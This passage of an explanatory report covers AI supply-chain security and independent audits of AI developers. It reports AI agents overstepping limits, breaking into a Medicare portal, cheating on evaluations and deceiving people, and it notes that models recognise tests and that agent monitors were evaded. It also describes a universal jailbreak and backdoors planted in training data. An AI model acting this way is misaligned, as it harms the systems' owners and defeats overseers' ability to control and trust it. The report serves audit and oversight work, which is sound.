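The bank would then choose controls. For the connecting package, it could insist on exact versions, wait three days before installing a new release, and issue short-lived keys that each open only one system. If these measures cut the chance of a breach to 0.5% and the harm to £1 million, the average loss would fall from £100,000 to £5,000 a year.

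The bank can do little about the chance of a backdoor, so it limits the damage one could do. The assistant can't make payments, and the records system shows it only the account of the customer who has logged in. If these limits cut the worst-case loss from £20 million to £500,000, the average loss would be between £50 and £5,000 a year, even though the bank had learned nothing new about the model.

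Finally, the bank records the risk that remains, who accepted it and when they will review it. The entry for the connecting package might read: "£5,000 a year; accepted by the head of digital banking; review in six months; urgent security fixes skip the three-day wait." Urgent fixes are exempt because the wait, which protects the bank from malicious updates, also delays repairs. If a thief later exploits a flaw in the package, the bank can check the record to see whether it had considered that possibility.

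### Lists, fingerprints and signatures

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable version of the list that the bank's staff began with, covering the datasets, models, software and services in a system. Two entries for the assistant might look like this, with a real fingerprint and source-code reference from LiteLLM's list of checked versions.

| Field | Connecting package | Rented model |
|---|---|---|
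| Name and version | litellm 1.82.6 | The developer's model name and release date |
| Supplier | LiteLLM | The developer |
| Fingerprint | 164a3ef3e19f309e… | None, because the bank never receives the weights |
| Built from | Source-code version 38d477507dad | Earlier models, not disclosed |
| Training data | Not applicable | Public summary only |
| Depends on | Other packages, each with its own entry | Cloud service; data suppliers not disclosed |

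A bank with such a list could have searched it on 24 March and known within minutes whether it was running a bad version. Without one, it might not have known that it had LiteLLM at all. An analysis Willison cites found that 2,337 other packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them didn't exclude the bad versions. The list's entry for the model is much less useful, because a bill of materials can contain only what suppliers disclose. If the bank's developer had used Mercor, Mercor wouldn't have appeared on the list.

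A file's fingerprint, or hash, changes if someone alters even one letter of the file. After the March attack, LiteLLM computed fingerprints for its earlier releases, searched the files for known malicious code and compared them with its public source code. Customers could then check their own copies against the published fingerprints. But the fingerprint has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the fingerprint next to it.

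Digital signatures reduce this problem. The publisher keeps a private key and gives everyone a matching public key. Its software uses the private key to turn the file's fingerprint into a signature. The bank's software uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to that exact file. An attacker who alters the file can't produce a valid signature without the private key. LiteLLM began signing its server images soon after the March attack.

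A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it, but not that the file was harmless when it was signed. If a developer unknowingly trains a backdoor into a model from 250 planted documents and then signs the weights, every customer's copy will contain the backdoor and still pass the check. The signature does rule out tampering on the way to the customer, so investigators would know to look at the developer's data and systems.

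### Build records and dataset provenance

A build record lists the source code that went into a piece of software, the system that built it and the instructions that system followed. When the build system signs the record, the record becomes an attestation that other software can check automatically. According to PyPI, users can then tell when a release didn't come through a project's usual process. This check could have exposed the March versions, which the attackers uploaded directly.

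A signed record of where the software came from would probably not have helped in October. The malicious version came out of LiteLLM's real release system, so the record would have been accurate and the system's signature valid. To catch it, someone would have had to examine the code, or at least notice that the source had changed without approval.

Build records are also weaker for models than for ordinary software, because an outsider can't check one by retraining the model and comparing fingerprints. A record of a training run can still be useful if the training system creates it automatically, since that would be harder for a developer to falsify than a description written afterwards. Cryptographic proofs about a running model address the separate question of which model produced a given answer.

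Dataset provenance is a record of where training material came from and what the developer did to it. For the hospital's translator, the developer might record that a batch of 40,000 prescriptions came from a named hospital group in March 2025, that a named model translated them into Spanish, and that two pharmacists corrected a sample. If that model later proved faulty, the supplier could find every translator trained on its output.

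The poisoning experiments suggest how detailed such records need to be. A record that lists only websites would miss planted comments, because an untrustworthy person can post on a reputable website. Subliminal learning gives developers a reason to record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data, and which model that one was derived from, since traits pass most strongly between closely related models. Even a perfect record doesn't make the data safe, but once somebody has found a problem, investigators can use the record to work out where to look and which other models to withdraw.

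### How far organisations use these tools

The LiteLLM breach gives a rough idea of how few precautions were in place. Nearly half of installations automatically took the newest version, and LiteLLM's own build system did so with its security scanner. The maintainers switched to PyPI's more secure publishing method, which replaces long-lived credentials with short-lived ones, only after the attack. Schneier, a well-known security expert, called bills of materials, build records and signing "really boring things" that the industry still has to do.

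SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, can both describe models and datasets, and the Open Source Security Foundation released a common tool for signing models in April 2025. These tools are most useful for models that customers download, because a bank that rents a model over the internet never receives a file whose signature it could check.

Official guidance recommends much the same measures. In May 2025 security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly advised organisations to track where their AI data comes from, verify it with fingerprints and sign any later changes. That advice isn't binding, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, will require makers of software products to keep a bill of materials from December 2027. The list has to cover only top-level components, though, and many companies that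 received the bad LiteLLM versions would have got them through another package.

PyPI gave more modest advice after the attack. It told developers to record the exact version and fingerprint of every package they use, and to set their installation software to ignore any release less than about three days old. PyPI had removed the bad LiteLLM versions within three hours, so a developer who waited three days would not have installed them. But waiting works only if somebody examines new packages in the meantime. In March, PyPI depended on 13 reports from users, the first of which arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

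## What an independent audit examines and what it can conclude

Fingerprints and signatures can show that a file is the one its publisher released, but somebody still has to examine how the publisher works and whether its claims are true. An auditor does this by checking claims against set criteria, using evidence the public cannot see, and reporting a conclusion. People often use "audit" to mean a different and usually smaller examination.

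### Five kinds of examination

| | What the examiner does | What a good result for the hospital's translator would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Gives the model set tasks and scores the results | It translated 98 of these 100 prescriptions correctly |
| Red-teaming | Tries to make the system fail, as an attacker would | These people, in the time they had, could not make it reveal patients' data |
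| Audit | Checks claims against criteria, using private records as well as tests | The supplier's stated error rate is probably right, to a given level of confidence |
| Certification | Confirms that a product or company meets a published standard | The supplier met the standard on the date of the certificate |
| Inspection | Looks directly at premises, equipment or records, often with legal powers | The inspector saw no breach in what she looked at |

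An auditor can use evaluations and red-teaming as evidence, and a certifier can rely on an audit. Before OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in 2024, more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries tested it in 45 languages, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A varied group like this can find failures nobody thought to list. Its findings can't show how often those failures happen in ordinary use, because red-teamers deliberately try to cause them and most users don't.

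Some companies also have internal auditors, who work apart from the product teams and check whether staff follow the company's rules. They know the business and can look at records all year. But the company employs them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that they are too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance on their own. An outside auditor could still use the internal auditors' records after checking some of them.

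Outside assessors don't always check the developer's work either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment in Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025):

- **Confirmation** means examining the developer's own tests and reasoning. The assessor might run the tests again, review their design, or follow the argument from the results to the decision to release. Running them again can expose a scoring error. A design review can show that a "bioweapons" test really measures general microbiology, but it won't catch a bug that appears only when the test runs.
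- **Robustness** means testing the same safety claim with methods the assessor has chosen, including attacks on the safeguards.
- **Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks.

A developer that says it "worked with outside experts" could mean any of these. Supplementation may improve the model, but it gives the public little reason to believe the developer's claims, because the assessor is doing part of the developer's work instead of checking it.

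### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves rather than the company itself. An auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time | Access | Evidence | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some private documents | Their own tests, brief red-teaming, a few interviews, and the company's word for much of the rest | Practices that differ from the paperwork, and abilities that are hard to draw out |
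| AAL-2: moderate | Several months | Some model internals, logs, safety documents, and staff in several departments | Repeats of the company's tests, longer red-teaming, decision records, and a check that the tested model is the one in use | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sustained concealment |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | Every model in full, and any document, decision or relevant employee | Continuous monitoring of training, releases and computing use | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
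| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and the hardware itself | Several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, for example those that have recently had a system within three months of the best. They thought AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, though governments might eventually need AAL-4 to check an agreement between the United States and China. They guess that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Several of them work for organisations that assess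 AI companies, so they know the practical problems but also stand to gain if demand for audits grows.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead readers about the company. If an auditor had examined the public version of ChatGPT in June, she could have got every detail right and missed the internal agent that broke into the Medicare portal. Her findings can also go out of date within days if the developer switches on a new tool. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. And a company can guard its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, which would give a thief a copy without any of the safeguards she tested.

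### Following one claim through an audit

Suppose a developer advertises a coding agent by claiming, "Our agent stays within the systems you authorise." An auditor can't test this claim as it stands. It doesn't name a version of the agent, and it's unclear whether reading a public web page or trying a password that a firewall then rejects would count as leaving those systems. After some discussion, the auditor and developer agree on a claim that could be proved false: "In at least 99.9% of customers' tasks, version 3 of the agent, with its standard tools, sends no command or login attempt to a private computer outside the customer's list."

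Next she chooses her criteria. She counts blocked attempts as failures, since the next customer might not have a firewall, and writes down how many failures would lead her to reject the claim. Doing this before she sees any results makes it harder for her or the developer to explain away unfavorable ones. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no detailed, generally accepted set of criteria exists for frontier AI, so she draws on the law, security standards and the developer's own safety framework.

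The auditor asks the developer for the agent as customers receive it, a second copy with the monitoring switched off, the agent's reasoning records, and the company's incident logs. The developer agrees not to look at her tests, because it could otherwise train the next version to pass them. If the developer withholds the incident logs without a good reason, she should count that against the claim she is auditing.

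Then she repeats some of the developer's tests, beginning with results that are surprising or close to a limit. The developer had reported 2,000 runs without a failure. She finds that its scoring program passed 150 runs in which the agent crashed before doing anything, which leaves 1,850 valid runs. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeat tests often reveal problems like this, including scoring biases and results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt.

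She uses two sets of tasks for her new tests. The first is a random sample of 3,000 past customer requests, and the agent never leaves the authorised systems while handling them. The second is 200 tasks designed to induce it to leave them, such as a job it can't finish with the permitted tools when a nearby file contains a forgotten password to someone else's server. The agent uses the password twice.

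The auditor also interviews staff, because documents alone won't explain what the company does with such findings. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The auditor asks the engineers who receives the agent's security alerts and what happened the last time one arrived on a Saturday. The developer promises in its framework to respond within an hour, but according to the log, the Saturday alert went unanswered for two days.

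The auditor also has to confirm that customers are using the same system she tested. She compares the instructions, filters and tools, then sends the same prompts to her test copy and the public service to see whether the pattern of answers matches. She finds that the model is the same, but the developer has added a web-browsing tool since her tests began.

The developer may correct factual errors in her draft and have its objections recorded. Her final opinion is that the claim holds for version 3 without the browsing tool, with 95% confidence and at moderate assurance. She reports the two stolen logins and the late alert, and states that she didn't examine models used only by the developer's staff. Accountants would call this a qualified opinion, because it supports the claim with stated exceptions. They give an adverse opinion when they find that a claim is wrong in important respects,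 and a disclaimer when they can't get enough evidence to judge.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Even without the exceptions, the auditor's result would allow more failures than a customer might expect. Suppose the agent fails each task with probability p, and each result is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

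n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If customers then run the agent ten million times, as many as 10,000 failures would be compatible with the auditor's results. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but her tests can't establish that. A single failure in the 3,000 tasks would have raised the bound to about 0.16%, too high to support a claim of 99.9% reliability.

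Showing that the rate is below one in a million would require three million clean tasks. At ten minutes each, they would take one machine 57 years, or 1,000 machines three weeks. This is feasible if the software checks its own results, but not if a person has to read each transcript.

The calculation also assumes that future use will resemble the test, and it often won't. Customers find new uses for the agent, and the developer updates it. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. An attacker searches for inputs that cause failures and can reuse any that work, so a low average failure rate on ordinary tasks doesn't show that the agent is safe from attack.

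The tests may not be independent either. If the 3,000 runs were 100 tasks repeated 30 times each, and the agent always handled a given task the same way, the auditor would have only 100 independent results. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 3%, or up to 300,000 failures in ten million uses. Missed failures also raise the bound. If her software detects only 80% of failures, finding none in 3,000 separate tasks supports a bound of 0.125%, not 0.1%.

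### Why one try per question is not enough

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent models are from one try to the next. The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 models every question six times. A normal score is the share of tries a model gets right. The researchers' stricter score estimates how often a model would get all 16 tries right if it attempted each of the four questions in a group four times.

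The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure (63.0% against 92.4%). A buyer who saw only the single-try scores might think the two models were almost interchangeable.

The same figures show that repeated tries aren't independent. If Opus 5.5 had an independent 91.2% chance of being right on each try, it would get 16 in a row right only 0.912¹⁶, or 23%, of the time. Its actual score was much higher because its errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. An auditor can find inconsistent answers by repeating a question,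 but she needs new questions to find more that the model always gets wrong.

Small changes in a question can greatly affect how often models get it wrong. In one group of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11 in 324. An auditor who tested only one of those three would have seen hardly any problem.

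These scores don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. On the original question in each group, 90.8% of individual human answers were correct. The perfect scores are also uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one try right in all 136 groups, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to 97.3%, because 136 successes can't rule out a rare kind of question that the model would never solve.

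### How the test setup changes the result

For an agent, the score also depends on the software around the model, which evaluators call the harness. It supplies the model's instructions and tools, keeps track of earlier steps and controls what happens after an error. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state what kind of claim their test supports, because each kind needs a different setup. To show what a model can do, they should use the strongest realistic harness and a generous budget. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could carry out. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same.

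The number of tokens a model may use during testing can by itself change an audit's conclusion. In cyberattack exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the higher limit. A report based on the lower limit would have understated the danger, and even the results at the higher limit give only a lower bound on what the model can do.

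OpenAI also wants evaluators to report how they looked for false results. A model can score too low because it refuses a task, underperforms on purpose, or receives a task with a missing file, and too high because it has seen the answers before or found a way to cheat. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. People then read the transcripts, found that it had cheated on some tasks, and cut the estimate to about six hours.

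OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its products, but its advice to push models as hard as possible doesn't obviously favour the company, because such testing makes dangerous abilities easier to find. A larger problem is that the guidance leaves open how to test a model's tendency to misbehave, which is what Services Australia would have wanted to know.

### What outside assessors have found

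Government testing has the clearest record of changing products. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. In 2025 OpenAI gave both institutes early versions of its o3 model, according to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). OpenAI also worked with the private assessors METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and gave outside assessors both early versions and final launch candidates.

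The UK institute's experts later found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5. This kind of attack uses a single method to defeat a model's safeguards on many different requests, and theirs worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI supplied. The testers used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to build software that repeated the attack at every step of a longer task.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose. It told the model that high scores might lead to the removal of some abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test. None of the comparison runs showed such signs. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo could have reported only the high scores. OpenAI considers the result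 reassuring but cautions against reading too much into it.

METR moved from testing single models to assessing companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored them. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down, and it expected the risk to grow within months.

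To gather evidence, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and tried to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents, acting as a misbehaving agent might. The researcher succeeded with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. Current models have to write such notes to plan anything difficult.

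METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish. OpenAI had taken part in the assessment, but identifying the danger did not prevent the Medicare break-in, which fits METR's description well and happened the month after METR published the report.

The four companies couldn't veto the report, a new restriction, but they could redact private information and withdraw without METR telling anyone. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. So a reader can trust the report's overall conclusion more than its lack of criticism of any particular company.

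METR's deepest access so far was at Anthropic. In September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies to verify a slowdown in development. In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October, used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and took no payment (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). The time spent and the interviews resemble those of an AAL-2 audit. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and it was answering the narrower question of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own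 research.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate depends heavily on method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace under different analyses of the test scores, and is 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. Outsiders can't easily judge which figure is best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

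A second METR publication, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is closer to an auditor's opinion on a stated claim. Anthropic's public report in August had assessed the risks of automated research. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

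Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its best estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but only someone who had seen both versions could have known that "about two" would have been more informative.

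Outside tests can also cause harm, as the summer's escapes from security tests showed. According to OpenAI (2026), some cyber tests deliberately use model versions with weaker safeguards. An assessor who asks for such a version therefore needs her own secure computers or has to work on the developer's.

### Whether the science is ready for audit opinions

Some critics think audit opinions on advanced AI are premature. Financial auditors have detailed standards to apply, but as Krywko points out, there is no accepted standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. A model, unlike a set of accounts, may also respond to the auditor's presence. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person seemed to work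 at an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the problem harder to detect. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field doesn't really know how to solve it.

Chiodo suggests sampling how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that this won't help auditors anticipate new problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A qualified-sounding audit opinion based on tests that don't work could do more harm than no opinion, because people would rely on it.

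Much of an audit covers a company's practices rather than its model's behaviour. An auditor can check whether staff followed the release rules, who can copy the weights, whether test computers have a route to the internet, and how long staff take to respond to security alerts. Penetration testers have done this kind of work for years, and it doesn't require a theory of how models think. In OpenAI's case, an auditor could have asked in the spring how soon anyone reviewed the agents' training and test runs, and whom the company would notify if an agent broke into somebody else's system. The company's slow handling of the Medicare break-in suggests that the answers would have been useful.

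This reply supports opinions about practices and security, but it isn't a reason to trust claims about what a model will do. A company can follow its release rules perfectly and still release a dangerous model if the rules depend on a poor test. In the coding-agent audit, the auditor could be almost certain that the alert had waited two days, because the log matched the staff's account. She could be much less sure how the agent would behave with the new browsing tool, and the honest course was to leave that out of her opinion until she had tested it.

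## Who chooses, pays and accredits the auditors

The auditor who examined the coding agent reported two stolen logins and a security alert that went unanswered for two days. Her client paid for the audit and will decide next year whether to hire her again. If she would have lost the client by giving a harsher opinion, a mild one is weaker evidence, so the rules for choosing and paying auditors affect how much outsiders should believe them. In the United States, most of these rules are new. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, though it doesn't license auditors. California will register auditors by 2029 but doesn't require frontier developers to hire one.

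### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor's independence depends on at least five things: who selects her, who pays her, who sets the scope of her work, who may publish the results, and who can dismiss her. A developer that controlled all five could pick a firm known for quick approvals, promise it a bonus for a good result, exclude its internal models, withhold a bad report, and hire a different firm next time. A law that removes one of these powers may leave the others intact. If the state chose the auditor but the developer still set the scope, her report could be honest and still not cover the models that most need auditing.

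Payment gets the most attention. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations that can easily become dependent on money from the companies they assess. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it still needs good relations with developers, because an assessor that loses access to the leading developers has little left to assess, however it is funded.

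Some assessors depend less on the developers they assess. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research writes that losing the organization's official relationships with developers would be a "bummer" but would not threaten its existence. Researchers who test public products without asking permission are more independent still, because they have no client. However, they usually have only query access, and a company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that many speakers at a 2024 workshop wanted legal protection for these researchers. At present, assessors often have to give up some independence to get better access.

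### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private firm, which measured their emissions and reported to the pollution regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but each plant chose its own and paid it directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year test of an alternative.

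The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system. In the other, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements (a "back-check"). In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

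Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, whereas honest errors would have fallen on both sides of it.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters. A likely reason is that the regulator punished extreme violations most severely and could now see them.

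The results apply to AI only to a limited extent. The researchers changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so nobody knows which change mattered most. Their back-checks also depended on a quantity that a second team could measure again. Auditors of AI companies can recheck some evidence in this way, such as access records, response times and test scores, but they have no agreed way to measure whether a model has a hidden objective. If a second auditor disagreed with the first about a hidden objective, the second might be no more reliable.

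The other limit is the number of companies. Suppose inspectors recheck a random fifth of all audits. An auditor who falsifies ten reports then has a

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

or 89% chance that they recheck at least one. An auditor with a single AI client has only a 20% chance. A regulator could get round this by rechecking parts of each audit instead of whole audits. If it rechecked a fifth of the log entries, interviews and test results in every report, somebody who falsified ten of them would again face an 89% chance of a recheck.

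The finding that carries over best to AI is that most violations in Gujarat went unreported even though the auditors were certified. Licensing AI auditors would therefore not be enough if developers still chose and paid them.

### The allegations against Delve

Similar questions have come up over ordinary software security. LiteLLM, the company whose compromised package led to the Mercor breach, had got its security certifications with help from a startup called Delve. Delve sells software that collects evidence about a company's security practices and passes it to an outside auditor, who signs the report. Business customers often ask for these reports before they buy.

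In March 2026 an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve of helping customers get reports they hadn't earned, according to TechCrunch. The writer alleged that Delve made up evidence of board meetings and tests for customers, and drafted auditors' conclusions before the auditors had reviewed anything. Delve denied this and said that independent, licensed auditors issue the reports. It said it only gives customers templates for documenting what they do, and that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from its network.

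Even if every allegation is false, an auditor in the network has a reason not to be the strictest one in it, because she gets work through a company whose customers want to pass quickly. A rule against financial ties between the auditor and the audited company wouldn't necessarily cover this, because her tie is to the company that refers the work. After the March attack, LiteLLM said it would repeat its certification with a different company and find its own auditor. That removes the referral, but LiteLLM still chooses who examines it.

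The allegations also don't explain the attack on LiteLLM. A properly earned certificate would have shown that the company had certain security controls, but an auditor could still have missed the unpinned security scanner that let the attackers in.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.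 In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because that depends on what the researchers shared, what the policy said and whether OpenAI applied it equally to others. A company that holds model weights and customers' data needs rules about what employees may share, even with evaluators. But the case shows a gap in the five-part definition. OpenAI couldn't dismiss METR's staff, but it could dismiss employees who talked to them. If employees think they might lose their jobs for speaking to an auditor, they will tell her less, however independent she is.

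The new state laws do little to protect a developer's employees who speak to an outside auditor. Illinois protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues, but its list of recipients doesn't include auditors. California's law on auditors protects whistleblowers at the auditing firm, who may know that an audit was careless, but not those at the company under audit. A developer and its auditor could fill the gap with a contract that lets the auditor interview any relevant employee in private and bars the developer from punishing anyone for answering.

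### The Illinois audit law

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers roughly the same large developers as California's SB 53. From 2028, these developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they have followed their safety frameworks and met the law's disclosure rules.

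Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor is entitled to unredacted copies of all the documents and other information she reasonably needs, though the developer may make her read them on its premises and restrict her note-taking. She must sign a report that explains any material violations, assesses the company's internal controls, and discloses her methods and conflicts of interest.

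The developer still chooses the auditor, pays her and can replace her the following year. It publishes the report within 30 days and may first remove trade secrets and security details, as long as it describes what it removed and why. The attorney general receives the same redacted version. The law gives officials no express right to the full report, although a court might order the developer to hand it over in a lawsuit.

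A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough audit could cost more than the first fine. Embarrassment would probably deter a well-known developer more than the fine would.

Legislators argued over who would be qualified to audit. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, saw nothing in an early version of the bill to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. The final law requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with expertise in frontier AI safety. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) points out that the law sets up no licence, registry or disciplinary board. The article's two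 writers founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from a larger profession.

They think accounting firms know how to audit but lack expertise in frontier models, while evaluation labs have the expertise but also have research relationships with developers. They also say the law forbids these relationships, but its text forbids only a financial interest, and an unpaid research relationship like METR's with Anthropic might not count as one. METR might therefore qualify, even though it depends on developers' goodwill.

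TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgments about safety. The auditor mainly compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework, so a developer that makes vaguer promises leaves the auditor to rely more on her own opinion.

### California's rules, and whether an audit protects a company

California Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a public registry by 2029, after which auditors must register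 before selling audits of the AI controls that state law requires.

The independence rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors can't examine a system they helped to design or look for a job with the client during the audit. Their firms can't assign anyone who was responsible for the same matters at the client within the past 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit, but legislators removed that ban.

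Licensed accountants satisfy these rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The agency oversees other auditors and can remove them from the registry. In both cases the report goes to the audited company. The report must describe any gaps in the evidence, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Under the first draft of SB 813 to cover AI, a developer whose model had been certified could have used the certificate as a defence when someone sued over an injury. A later draft would have required courts to presume that such a developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Either rule would have given developers strong reasons to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier.

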